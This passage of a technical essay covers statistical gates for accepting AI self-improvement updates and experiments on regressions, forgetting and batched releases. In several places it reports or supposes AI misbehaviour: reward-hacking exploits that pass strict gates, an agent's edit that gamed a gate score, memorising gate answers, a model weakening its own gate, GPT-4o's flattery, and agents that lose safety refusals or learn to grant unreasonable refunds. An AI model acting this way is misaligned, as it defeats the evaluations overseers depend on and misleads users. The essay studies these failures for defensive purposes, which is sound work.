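In TRUST, each acceptance makes later tests easier, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine's tests only get harder. Easier tests are safe because each harmful update makes up a smaller share of the accepted updates as acceptances accumulate. If TRUST accepts a harmful update after two others, the run ends with at least three acceptances, so that update adds at most a third to the harmful share. The chance of accepting it was at most $\alpha_t$, so its expected contribution is at most $\alpha_t/3$, the amount TRUST deducts from the budget for that round. These deductions total at most 0.30, so the expected harmful share can't exceed 0.30. This limit holds even if the language model gives bad advice, though bad advice can waste the budget.

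Under the guarantee, an update counts as harmful only if it lowers the true score by at least a tolerated loss, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 points. Even a tie is therefore evidence in an update's favour, because it suggests that the update doesn't lower the true score by that much.

That is a generous tolerance, and the losses can accumulate. Five accepted updates that each lost nine points would add up to a loss of 45 points, though none would exceed the tolerance. Feng, Emerson and Simon described this danger in 2021 for updates to medical software, where it is known as bio-creep. Each version is nearly as good as the one before, but the latest is much worse than the first. A developer can guard against this by also comparing every new version with a fixed early one.

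### What the TRUST experiments found

Gao and colleagues tested the gates with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on the reading benchmarks HotpotQA and DROP and the programming benchmark APPS. They ran each combination of model and benchmark five times, with 30 rounds per run. In each round, the gate compared the versions on up to 40 problems from a pool of 200. They kept a separate set of 300 problems only for reporting results. The figures below are averages over the six combinations.

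| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that didn't improve the test score | Improving proposals accepted | Largest fall from an earlier score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

The fall from 45.59% to 2.78% is large. Both figures count every accepted update that failed to improve the test score as a false acceptance, which is a stricter definition than the guarantee uses. The standard errors imply that all of TRUST's false acceptances happened in two of its 30 runs.

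The final gains are much closer. TRUST's lead over the greedy gate is 1.2 points, which could be due to chance, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. TRUST could reach this result while rejecting about six out of seven improving proposals because Gao and colleagues planted faults in the starting instructions, as ZayxShawn did when testing PACE. On HotpotQA, for example, the agent began with an instruction to answer with the first title on the page and ignore everything else. A gate that accepts the few updates that repair such faults gets most of the available gain. The experiments are weaker evidence about a mature system in which every remaining gain is small.

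The Statistical Gödel Machine did badly partly because of the acceptance test Gao and colleagues used. The version in the table uses a conservative formula that requires a measured gain of about 32 points in the first test on 40 problems, and about 52 points by the thirtieth. Another version accepted no updates. Wu and colleagues' own experiments used betting tests or much larger samples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the chance of even one false acceptance.

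In one of its mistakes, the greedy gate accepted a harmful change of the kind these gates are supposed to prevent. In round 17 of a run on APPS, the agent changed an instruction so that it would stop working on a problem once its program passed the first example. The score on 40 gate problems rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the gate accepted the change, but the score on the 300 test problems fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of the test problems asked for the fewest and most days off in a Martian year of a given length. The new program ignored days left over after the last full week but still passed the first example.

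That update lost about eight points, so TRUST's guarantee would not have counted it as harmful. A smaller tolerance could have, but it would also make the gate much more cautious. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TRUST accepted no updates with a tolerance of zero and gained only 4.9 points with a tolerance of five. It gained 11.6 points with a tolerance of 10. Raising the tolerance to 15 brought no more gain, and 58% of the updates accepted at that setting failed to improve the test score. The good results depend on a tolerance that is neither too small nor too large, and a developer with a different task would have to find it again.

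### Does a constant cover the bias from reuse?

TRUST draws its 40 problems from the same pool of 200 in every round, so by the sixth round about two thirds of the problems it draws have already appeared in a test. To correct for this, TRUST requires more evidence from problems it may have used before. Gao and colleagues set this correction to a constant 0.01, which is equivalent to two points of score. The guarantee therefore assumes that reuse never makes a harmful update look more than two points better, on average, than the worst loss TRUST allows.

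The procedure does not enforce that assumption. Some of TRUST's permitted edits add as many as three past problems to the agent's memory. Suppose an update stores the correct answers to three of the 40 problems from the first round, and the incumbent got all three wrong. In the second round, those answers alone would add 7.5 points to the update's average gain on reused problems, almost four times the allowance. The effect would shrink as more of the pool came into use, because three answers change an average over 200 problems less than an average over 40.

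Gao and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a deliberately harsh test with a greedy gate, which used the same 20 problems to propose and judge every update. The agent's gain on those problems reached 24.4 points. On new problems, the agent was 5.1 points better than at the start after the first round, but 2.2 points worse by the tenth. The gap between the results on reused and new problems was about 27 points, an average of more than two points per round.

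One accepted update stored a question about a Lady Gaga album along with its answer, and the agent then got that question right. But the memory also came up for other questions containing the word "album" and limited how many paragraphs the agent read. On a question about a Korean band, this limit excluded the paragraph the agent needed. Across the 100 new problems, the update made 13 results worse and none better.

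This test shows that the bias can exceed two points when the agent can remember the problems, but it doesn't refute the assumption for TRUST's normal setup, which has ten times as many problems and a stricter gate. Varying the constant didn't settle its proper value. Without correction, 23% of accepted updates failed to improve the test score, compared with 10% at the chosen setting, but each figure comes from five runs and has a standard error of at least 10 points. A correction three times as large eliminated these errors but reduced the gain from 11.6 points to 7.1, and one five times as large reduced it to 2.8. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the right constant from data.

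A developer can check the allowance by scoring some updates on both the gate pool and new problems. But measuring a two-point bias this way takes thousands of new problems, and a developer who has that many could use them in the gate instead.

### What caution costs

Testing every update on new problems avoids the bias, but the supply soon runs out. Detecting a one-point gain takes 6,200 problems, so 100 updates would use 620,000, or about 2.3 million under the Statistical Gödel Machine's shrinking limits. SelfWrite's whole pool of maths problems would be enough for two tests.

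Screening candidates on problems that the model has already seen, and using new problems only for the few that look best, takes fewer new problems. Alternatively, each test can use a new random sample from a large fixed pool. Wu and colleagues prove that this remains valid even when the same problem comes up again, provided that nobody changes the candidate after drawing the sample. But the result then applies only to the score on that pool. If the model gradually learns the pool, its score there can rise while its performance on other problems stays the same.

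A gate can also stop accepting updates, even if good proposals keep arriving. Wu and colleagues prove that this eventually happens if the error limits add up to a finite total and the evidence in each test is suitably bounded. The theorem doesn't specify when acceptances will stop, and the bound for their own simulation is far too large to predict it. TRUST partly avoids the problem by rewarding acceptances, but it requires the length of the run to be known in advance. If 300 rounds shared the same budget of 0.30, an update in the first round would need a wealth of 1,000 instead of 100. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-improvement can go, and that it may stall in practice.

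### The limit from learning theory

All these gates have to allow for the number of tests. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) instead consider the variety of models the updates could produce, which they measure by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which a family of models includes a match for every possible answer key. If a family can do this on a gate set of 500 questions, some model in it will score 100% even when the key is random, so a perfect score is no evidence of skill.

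Their main theorem is that a self-modifying system can guarantee learning from any unchanging source of independent examples if and only if the set of all models it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. In their example, a program separates points on a line with a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its utility. Each increase looks reasonable, but at degree 499 the program can match any labelling of 500 points. If the degree can rise without limit, no amount of data is enough to guarantee learning.

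Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The updated model must belong to a family whose VC dimension is at most $K$, and its measured gain must be at least

$$2\varepsilon + \tau, \qquad \varepsilon \approx c\,\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of gate problems, $\delta$ the chance of error, $c$ a constant and $\tau$ the real improvement that each update must bring. The developer can reuse the gate set as often as they like, because the error margin $\varepsilon$ covers every model in the family at once. They have to fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the gate set. The rule also limits the length of the run, since a model that starts with 30% errors can accept at most 30 updates that each remove at least one point.

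For language models, the number of problems required is enormous. Suppose updates can only rewrite an instruction of 200 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000. The standard bound for a finite family then requires about 11.5 million problems to bring $\varepsilon$ down to one point, and an update would still have to show a gain of more than two points. If updates can change all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits each, the bound requires about 390 trillion problems. Such a model technically meets the theorem's condition, because its capacity is finite, but the guarantee requires too many problems to be useful.

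Wang and colleagues point out that modern models often do far better on new data than worst-case bounds predict, so the theorem doesn't show that self-adapting models will fail. It is more useful as a warning about components that can grow, such as a memory. A memory with room for 200 questions and answers could hold TRUST's entire gate pool. Limiting the memory's size, or keeping gate problems out of it, removes the easiest way to raise the score without learning anything general.

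### What the guarantees cover

Each guarantee applies only to the score the developer chose to measure. Wu and colleagues say that budget accounting can't repair a badly chosen objective, contaminated data or a changed evaluator. An update can also raise the average score while breaking something users rely on.

The mathematics also assumes that the source of problems stays the same. A self-adapting model can change that source, because once updated it acts differently, meets different situations and collects different data. Sengupta calls it an open conjecture whether the classical guarantees still hold in such a loop. Wang and colleagues add that their rule holds only while the gate is protected, since a model that can edit its gate may have a reason to weaken it.

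A strict gate can favour reward hacking, because exploits often produce larger gains than genuine improvements. Suppose 20% of candidate updates are one point better and 0.5% gain 10 points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. With 500 problems, a genuine one-point improvement would pass the Statistical Gödel Machine's hundredth test about once in 10,000 attempts, while an exploit would pass most of the time. Almost every update accepted at that stage would be an exploit, but the exploits would not count as false acceptances because they do raise the measured score.

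## Finding what an update has broken

An update can raise a model's average score while breaking answers that used to be right. Suppose a hospital tests its assistant on 500 problems of three kinds, and an update fixes 30 problems that the current version gets wrong but breaks 20 that it gets right.

| Kind of problem | Problems | Incumbent solves | Fixed | Broken | Updated model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
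| Letters to patients | 300 | 225 | 20 | 4 | 241 |
| Appointment questions | 150 | 105 | 10 | 2 | 113 |
| Drug dose checks | 50 | 40 | 0 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 500 | 370 | 30 | 20 | 380 |

The score rises from 74% to 76%, so a greedy gate would accept the update, even though the assistant now gets almost half of its dose checks wrong. A paired test at the 5% level would reject the update, because chance alone produces at least 30 wins in 50 disagreements about 10% of the time. But if the update had fixed 60 problems instead of 30, it would pass that test easily, even though the dose checks would be just as bad.

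The table shows the damage only because someone made dose checks a separate category. Otherwise, a person would have to read the 20 problems that the update broke to notice it. A paired test already identifies these problems, so saving a list of them takes no extra work.

Gains and losses also largely cancel out in real updates. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on 256 medical questions and tested it on 512 questions from each of four unrelated benchmarks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the average score rose by only 0.05 percentage points. Cho and colleagues therefore also report retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. In the hospital example, retention is 95% overall but only 65% for dose checks.

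Some answers are lost only because predictions vary between runs, so retention counts against an update only if it is lower than the retention between two runs of the incumbent.

### Making broken problems count for more

SAGE, the gate that uses the exact McNemar test, also penalises broken problems separately from the average. If an update fixes $w$ problems and breaks $\ell$, SAGE calculates

$$\Delta_\lambda = w - \lambda\ell,$$

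where $\lambda$ is at least 1, and rejects the update unless the result is positive. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the hospital's update gets $30 - 1.5 \times 20 = 0$ and fails. SAGE also limits the share of previously solved problems that an update may break. The hospital's update breaks 20 of 370, or 5.4%, so a 5% limit would reject it no matter how many other problems it fixed.

The statistical test also becomes stricter. SAGE assumes that a useless update wins each disagreement with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ rather than 1/2. The probability of eight wins and no losses is 0.4% when $\lambda = 1$, 3.9% when $\lambda = 2$ and 10% when $\lambda = 3$, so this result no longer passes a 5% test when $\lambda = 3$.

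Wang and colleagues tested SAGE with SkillOpt, a system that edits an agent's written instructions and normally uses a greedy gate. They ran four models on five benchmarks with each gate. Edits that passed SkillOpt's own gate made the agent fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the problems it had been solving. With SAGE, the range was 0% to 5.1%. The rate was lower with SAGE in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and equal in the other. Final scores were higher with SAGE in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. The paired comparison contributed 6.20 of those points, and the statistical test contributed 2.53.

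The final scores are better evidence than the regression rates, because a gate that rejects edits for breaking problems will show few broken problems among the edits it accepts. The scores have no error bars, and Wang and colleagues tuned SAGE's three settings on held-out data, which may have given it some advantage. Even so, SAGE led in every combination, which is unlikely to be luck. Its gains were largest on the two benchmarks where SkillOpt's own gate had done the most damage.

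SAGE applies the same penalty to every problem that an update breaks, so 14 wrong drug doses receive the same penalty as 14 clumsy letters. To penalize some errors more heavily, the developer has to decide in advance which problems matter most.

### Building a protected set

A protected set is a collection of problems that the incumbent handles well and that updates should not break. It should contain the tasks that users do most often and those where a mistake would be serious, even if they are rare. It should also contain problems that earlier updates fixed, because later updates can break them again. The developer should run the incumbent several times and keep only the problems it solves reliably, because a problem it solves half the time will appear to break in half of all tests, even if the update has no effect on it.

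The set must be fairly large to catch damage that affects a small share of cases. If an update breaks a share $b$ of the behaviour that the set represents, $k$ randomly chosen problems include at least one broken case with probability $1-(1-b)^k$.

| Share of working behaviour broken | 2 problems | 50 problems | 300 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 10% | 92% | over 99% |
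| 20% | 36% | over 99% | over 99% |

The developer should also set a separate limit on the tolerated drop for each group of problems before seeing any results. A hospital might tolerate a loss of three points on letters but none on dose checks. One option is for the gate to reject an update only when there is clear evidence of a drop larger than the limit, but this lets many damaging updates through if the group is small. The other is to accept an update only when the evidence rules out a larger drop. If the old and new versions of the model disagree on 5% of problems, ruling out a two-point drop takes about 770 problems, the same number as detecting a two-point gain.

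The second rule is safer but becomes too strict when there are many groups. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups, it has an 11% chance of passing in all ten. It makes sense to use the strict rule for the few groups where damage would be serious and the lenient one for the rest.

### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* provides the fullest test of a protected set on self-made updates. In its system, separate software scores an agent's work after every turn. If a score stalls or falls and a closer check confirms a fault, the software saves the session and notifies the agent. The agent then writes itself a rule, such as checking a file's path before deleting anything.

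The gate tests the rule by replaying up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions. Scores range from 0 to 1. To pass, the rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session, without lowering any score in any replayed session by 0.05 or more. A session that failed on one measure still counts as protected on the measures where it did well.

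The researchers ran the Harness 16 times, using four models on tasks with apps, command lines and customer service, and paired each run with a run of the same agent without the Harness. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. It used replayed evidence to decide 803 of the rules, accepting 420 and rejecting 383. Of the 383 rejected rules, 172 fixed nothing. The other 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but harmed something that had worked, in one case lowering the task-completion score by 0.60. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted these 211 rules, which made up 55% of the rejections based on replay and about a quarter of all the decisions based on it.

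That count could be too high or too low. Scoring five sessions on four measures gives 20 comparisons in which a score could fall by chance. If noise alone caused a drop of 0.05 in 3% of those comparisons, and they were independent, a harmless rule would fail 46% of the time. The researchers didn't repeat replays to see how often the verdict changed, so some of the 211 rules may have done no harm. But a rule that broke one in twenty tasks would usually pass a check on two protected sessions, so some of the accepted rules were probably harmful.

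When the Harness can't replay a session, it checks only whether the failure becomes less common in the next three sessions and doesn't test any protected behaviour. This happened in all four runs on the command-line benchmark, where the gate rejected nothing.

Agents scored higher with the Harness in all 16 pairs, by 0.4 to 14.6 points on a 100-point scale. Only two of the 16 confidence intervals exclude zero, but higher scores in every pair would be very unlikely if the Harness had no effect. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the gate, because the researchers never ran the agents with rules that took effect without testing. The Harness also raised costs by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long.

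### Testing all accepted updates together

Rules that pass individual tests can still do harm when combined. In one of the Harness runs, the agent began 1.7 points ahead of the unmodified agent and ended 1.6 points behind, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Every test of a single rule had come out well. The rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many for the agent to use properly. This was the clearest decline among five runs with detailed records, three of which improved over time, so chance may explain part of it.

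The Harness checks for this problem by replaying all its saved sessions with all the current rules. But it flags only a drop of at least 0.05 in a single session, and the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. It also replays only sessions that once contained a failure. A better check would run the current version on a random sample of ordinary tasks and measure the average as well as the individual results. Including the original model in the comparison would also guard against bio-creep.

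### Forgetting in weight updates

Training on new material can erase a model's older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because a weight update changes the same numbers that store everything else the model has learned, whereas a new rule leaves the old ones in place.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL for forgetting by giving the model eight passages in sequence. After each update, they tested it on all the passages so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the edits accumulated, but didn't collapse. SEAL's reward covers only the current passage, so nothing in its training discourages forgetting.

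SEAL's procedure did much worse on a longer sequence. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied it to 100 passages in a row and compared it with their own system, SCoL. In SCoL, the model chooses which of its layers to update for each passage. It is rewarded for learning the new passage and penalized for forgetting earlier ones.

| Method | Accuracy right after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
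|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.30% | 14.64% |
| SCoL | 35.40% | 20.46% |

The penalty clearly helps, but even with it, the model could answer fewer questions about the passages after the full sequence of updates than before the first one. The average SCoL update improved the score on its own passage by about seven points, so a gate that tested only the current passage would probably have accepted most of the updates. Comparing the updated model with the original would have shown that the sequence as a whole did harm.

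*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate to SEAL that tests each edit on questions from earlier passages. If accuracy on those questions falls by more than a set limit, the gate scales down the weight change until the drop is within the limit. It rejects the edit if this would require shrinking the change to less than a tenth of its original size. With a limit of seven points, the gate accepted 43 of 84 edits unchanged, scaled down the other 41 and rejected none. After eight passages, the model was about five points more accurate than the original on average.

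It is hard to tell how much of this the gate achieved, because Hoy and Celik did no runs without one and the result for each passage has a standard error of five to ten points. The limit was also less precise than it looks, because SQuAD has only about five questions per passage. After the first passage, losing one answer lowers the score by about 20 points, so limits of seven and ten points both allow no lost answers.

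### Training methods that reduce forgetting

A gate can only reject or shrink harmful updates, so it is better if training produces fewer of them. The usual method is replay, which mixes examples of older tasks into the new training data. Developers often no longer have the original examples, so Cho and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model write replacements. They replayed four older tasks while training the model to classify the stance of a text, then measured its accuracy on four other tasks that were not in the training.

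| Training data | Gain on the new task (points) | Change on the four other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New task only, or with one older task | about 28 | −4.3 or −4.0 |
| New task and real examples of four older tasks | about 28 | +0.9 |
| New task and self-written examples of four older tasks | about 28 | +1.1 |

Replaying examples from four tasks also protected abilities that the replay did not target, while replaying examples from one task did almost nothing. But in these runs the replayed examples increased the total amount of training data. When Cho and colleagues instead kept the total at 256 examples and used 59 of them for replay, the worst loss on another task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on the new task also fell, from 1.17 to 0.49 points. This comparison used only two runs of each kind.

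Smaller training steps can help without using extra resources. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, the lowest learning rate gave a gain of 12 points on the new task, with 97% retention on other tasks. A rate 100 times higher made the model worse at the new task and reduced retention to 33%.

The training algorithm also affects how much a model forgets. Evolution strategies test many randomly altered copies of a model and shift its weights towards the better ones. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that this moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and steadily damaged earlier skills. Cognizant, a company that develops evolution strategies, responded to such findings in a post, *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026). Its researchers pulled the weights slightly back towards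 their original values after every step, which reduced the average performance loss from about five points to almost zero and added 1 to 2% to the running time. They also found severe forgetting with GRPO in some settings.

In Cognizant's experiments, accuracy on one benchmark fell by eight points early in training but recovered by the end, so a test halfway through would have given a misleading result. Even after the fix had removed most of the forgetting, the weights still moved much further than with GRPO. A gate that limits how far an update moves the weights is therefore a poor substitute for one that tests what the model can still do.

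### Damage to safety behaviour

Training on one task can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models misbehaved in unrelated areas, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. The training examples were deliberately bad, so a developer could in principle have filtered them out.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that safety can decline without such examples. They tested several systems before and after self-improvement. In one, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. Every version of it they tested became less safe, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training, safety fell gradually. Extra safety training afterwards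 raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

Updates to memory and procedures had similar effects with no change to the weights.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's stored strategies | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | Attack succeeds | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
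| Multi-step procedure for coding | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | Attack succeeds | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent had spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, storing lessons about how to fix bugs. These lessons looked harmless, and so did the improved procedure, which made three attempts at a problem and combined them into a final answer. But the last step favoured the most detailed attempt, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was to write malware. The fixes were short instructions, such as to treat stored lessons as reference material and decide independently, and they recovered only a small part of the loss.

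Damage can also appear suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered past cases and their ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped. A developer who tested such an agent once a month could miss the change for weeks.

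Later work supports the main finding. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that stored experience was often harmless even when it turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The experience described how to carry out a task, which led the agent to act when it should have refused. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that complete a task in an unsafe way and save the method as a reusable skill. It also reports a safeguard that stops such skills from spreading while keeping most of the benefit of self-improvement.

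A protected set could have caught these changes if it included requests that the model should refuse. The fall from 99.4% to 54.4% is so large that even 20 harmful requests would almost certainly have revealed it. The set also needs similar requests that the model should accept, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass. A filter for harmful training data would have missed most of these changes, and so would a test of coding ability.

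### Behaviour that nobody recorded

A protected set can't reveal damage to behaviour it doesn't cover, and it is hard to anticipate everything worth protecting. For example, the changes to GPT-4o that together made it flatter its users had each looked good separately. The set also becomes less informative with use, even if the model never sees its contents, because rejecting every update that harms the same 300 problems selects for updates that do their damage elsewhere.

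A developer can estimate that hidden damage by excluding a few groups of problems from the gate and testing the model on them only occasionally, as Cho and colleagues did with their four other tasks. If the model gets worse on those groups while holding steady on the protected ones, the protected set is too narrow. The developer can then add the groups that got worse to the protected set and choose new ones for the next check, preferably from a random sample of recent user requests.

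## Releasing updates singly or in batches

Most gates test one update at a time, but a developer can also collect several updates and release them together as one new version. This can save computing time, and a large combined gain is easier to prove than a small one. It also means fewer releases, each of which takes some work that hardly depends on its size. But a bad update can go unnoticed in a batch of good ones.

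### Updating on a schedule

SEAL's researchers favour updating on a schedule. Jyo Pari, one of them, told VentureBeat that a company could collect data for "a few hours or a day" and then make its self-edits at a set time, which would let it control the cost. Zweiger and colleagues report that each trial self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to train and score. SEAL's reward training tries five self-edits per passage and tests each one three times. A system that ran these trials one after another would take 8 to 11 minutes per passage and get through roughly 130 to 190 passages a day.

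Waiting doesn't reduce the computation each self-edit needs, so the savings depend on what the developer does with the collected data. They can remove duplicates, run the training when few people are using the hardware, and decide what is worth learning. Pari advises companies to store facts that change in a database the model can search, and to put only lasting knowledge into the weights.

The developer can also train the model once on all the passages. SEAL's score fell by only about three points when 200 passages shared one update instead of having one each, probably because the passages' weight changes interfered with each other. The comparison slightly favors the shared update, which trained on five self-edits per passage. But the higher score comes from 200 separate copies of the model, each trained on one passage. For a single model to learn all the passages from separate updates,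 it would have to receive them in sequence. When Wang, Gupta and colleagues tested SEAL's procedure on sequential updates, accuracy on earlier passages was 1.3%. Their setup was different, but the gap is so large that a single shared update is clearly the better way to absorb many facts.

A scheduled update can contain a single change. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that did household tasks in a text simulation by day and edited its own weights at night. One night it reviewed 128 practice episodes and found that 1,366 of its 4,418 steps had ended without an action because it was still reasoning when it reached the token limit. It ran 13 paired tests, chose one edit and confirmed it on 256 reserved tasks. The edit raised its success rate on new tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%. That night took 7.7 hours on one GPU, and the model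 kept no edits from the other three nights. Although it reviewed many episodes together, it made only one edit, so the gain can be attributed to that edit.

### How much evidence to collect for one update

A single failure is a poor reason to change a model permanently, since it may have resulted from an ambiguous request or from chance. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a production system for analysing sports data, therefore recommends waiting for evidence from several related cases.

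*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how the amount of evidence behind each update affects the result. An agent rewrote its own harness after every 10, 20, 40 or 80 tasks. It went through the same 80 tasks five times, and the researchers then tested it on 55 others.

| Tasks per update | Planned updates | Tokens spent per task in each update | Test tasks solved before | Test tasks solved after |
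|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 313,000 | 21 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 196,000 | 22 | 27 |
| 40 | 10 | 84,000 | 23 | 24 |
| 80 | 5 | 45,000 | 23 | 14 |

The agent used three to four million tokens on each update regardless of how many tasks it had to analyse, so with 80 tasks it used only a seventh as many tokens per task as with 10. Batches of 10 gave it little evidence for each change. They also required twice as many updates as batches of 20, and any update could break something.

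This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence that 20 is the right number. Each size had only one run, and a gain of five tasks out of 55 could easily be luck. In the main run, which also used 20 tasks per update, the agent solved only 6 of the 80 training tasks after the fourth pass, because an update had broken how it constructed messages, and 43 after the fifth. If Zheng and colleagues had stopped one pass earlier, 20 might have looked like the worst choice. There was also no gate to reject damaging updates. The safer conclusion is that a developer who gives the model more evidence should also give it more computing time to analyse it.

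### Proving ten gains at once

The statistical argument for batching is about how many updates go into a release, not how many tasks are behind each update. Suppose each of ten updates makes the model 0.3 points better, and the old and new versions disagree on 10% of problems. By the sample-size formula for a paired test, detecting one of these gains takes about 69,000 problems. If the gains add up to 3 points, detecting the total takes about 680.

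Few developers have 69,000 test problems, so batching may be the only practical way to test updates this small. Batching also reduces the number of tests, so the last one can have a looser error limit. If a developer tests 100 updates in groups of ten, the Statistical Gödel Machine's last test requires 19 straight wins, instead of the 31 required when updates are tested singly.

The calculation assumes that disagreement stays at 10%, but it will probably grow as the batch gets larger. Some disagreement is random variation between runs, which doesn't depend on batch size. The rest comes from real changes, which accumulate. If each update flipped a random tenth of the answers between right and wrong, about 45% of the answers would differ from the originals after ten updates.

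The calculation also assumes that the gains add, which they won't if several updates fix the same problems. For example, an edit that shortens the model's reasoning and an instruction to answer sooner may both fix answers that used to hit the token limit. Together they would then gain little more than either alone.

| Combined gain of ten updates | Disagreement | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10% | 680 |
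| 3 points | 45% | 3,100 |
| 1.5 points | 10% | 2,700 |
| 1.5 points | 45% | 12,400 |

Even if half the gain disappears and disagreement rises to 45%, testing the batch takes less than a fifth as many problems as testing one update alone. Batch testing loses this advantage only if the updates overlap almost completely or conflict.

Conflicts between updates are the more serious danger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company builds many of its ChatGPT updates by testing minor changes to the training process separately, combining them into a single model, and then evaluating that model for launch. The final evaluation is essential because any two changes could interfere with each other, and nobody is going to test all 45 pairs that ten changes form. It covers all the interactions at once, but only in behaviour that somebody thought to measure.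 The changes that may together have made GPT-4o flatter its users got through because the evaluation didn't measure flattery.

### A harmful update in a good batch

Suppose nine updates each make the model 0.5 points better and a tenth makes it 1.5 points worse. The total gain is 3 points, the same as from ten updates that each add 0.3 points. A gate that measures only the total can't distinguish these two batches, so it will usually accept both. Without the harmful update, the first batch would have gained 4.5 points.

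Untested proposals are too unreliable to combine. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) finds that in runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, only 49% of the agent's attempts to edit itself on SWE-bench produced a working agent. If a batch combined ten such edits and each worked or failed independently, all ten would work less than 0.1% of the time. On the Polyglot benchmark, where 75% of attempts worked, the figure would be about 6%. Running each edited agent on a few simple tasks would take little compute and remove most of the broken ones.

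Updates that run but make the model slightly worse are harder to remove. On 500 problems with 10% disagreement, a greedy gate accepts 74% of updates that are one point better and 22% of those that are one point worse. If half the proposals are good, the accepted updates improve the model by an average of 0.54 points each, so a batch of ten would gain more than five points. If only a fifth are good, the accepted updates make the model slightly worse on average, and a batch of ten would lose almost a point.

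A better approach is to check each update for serious harm and then test the remaining updates together for a gain. This works because a large loss is much easier to detect than a small gain. Detecting a gain of 0.5 points takes 24,700 problems, compared with about 2,700 for a loss of 1.5 points. With 2,700 problems, a developer could discard any update that scored more than one point below the current model. This would remove about 80% of updates that lower the score by 1.5 points and fewer than 1% of those that raise it by 0.5.

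### What each release costs

OpenAI says that before a ChatGPT update reaches everyone, it runs automated tests of maths, coding and general usefulness, and experts on its staff spend significant time talking to the model. It also runs safety tests, which include questions about suicide and health, and then tries the model on a small share of users in an A/B test. For models that might be at the frontier, it adds tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it could hardly have repeated the whole process every day.

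These costs aren't completely fixed, because experts have more to check in a release with twenty changes. Documentation also grows with the number of releases. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to publish the known limitations of incremental updates too.

Each release also creates work for customers. A company that has built a product on a model may need to retest its prompts and tools whenever the model changes. If retesting takes two days, the company can't keep up with daily releases. Fewer releases with advance notice would help, as would keeping the old version available for a while.

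The legal burden is less predictable. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The system card that many developers already publish with a new model can serve as the report.

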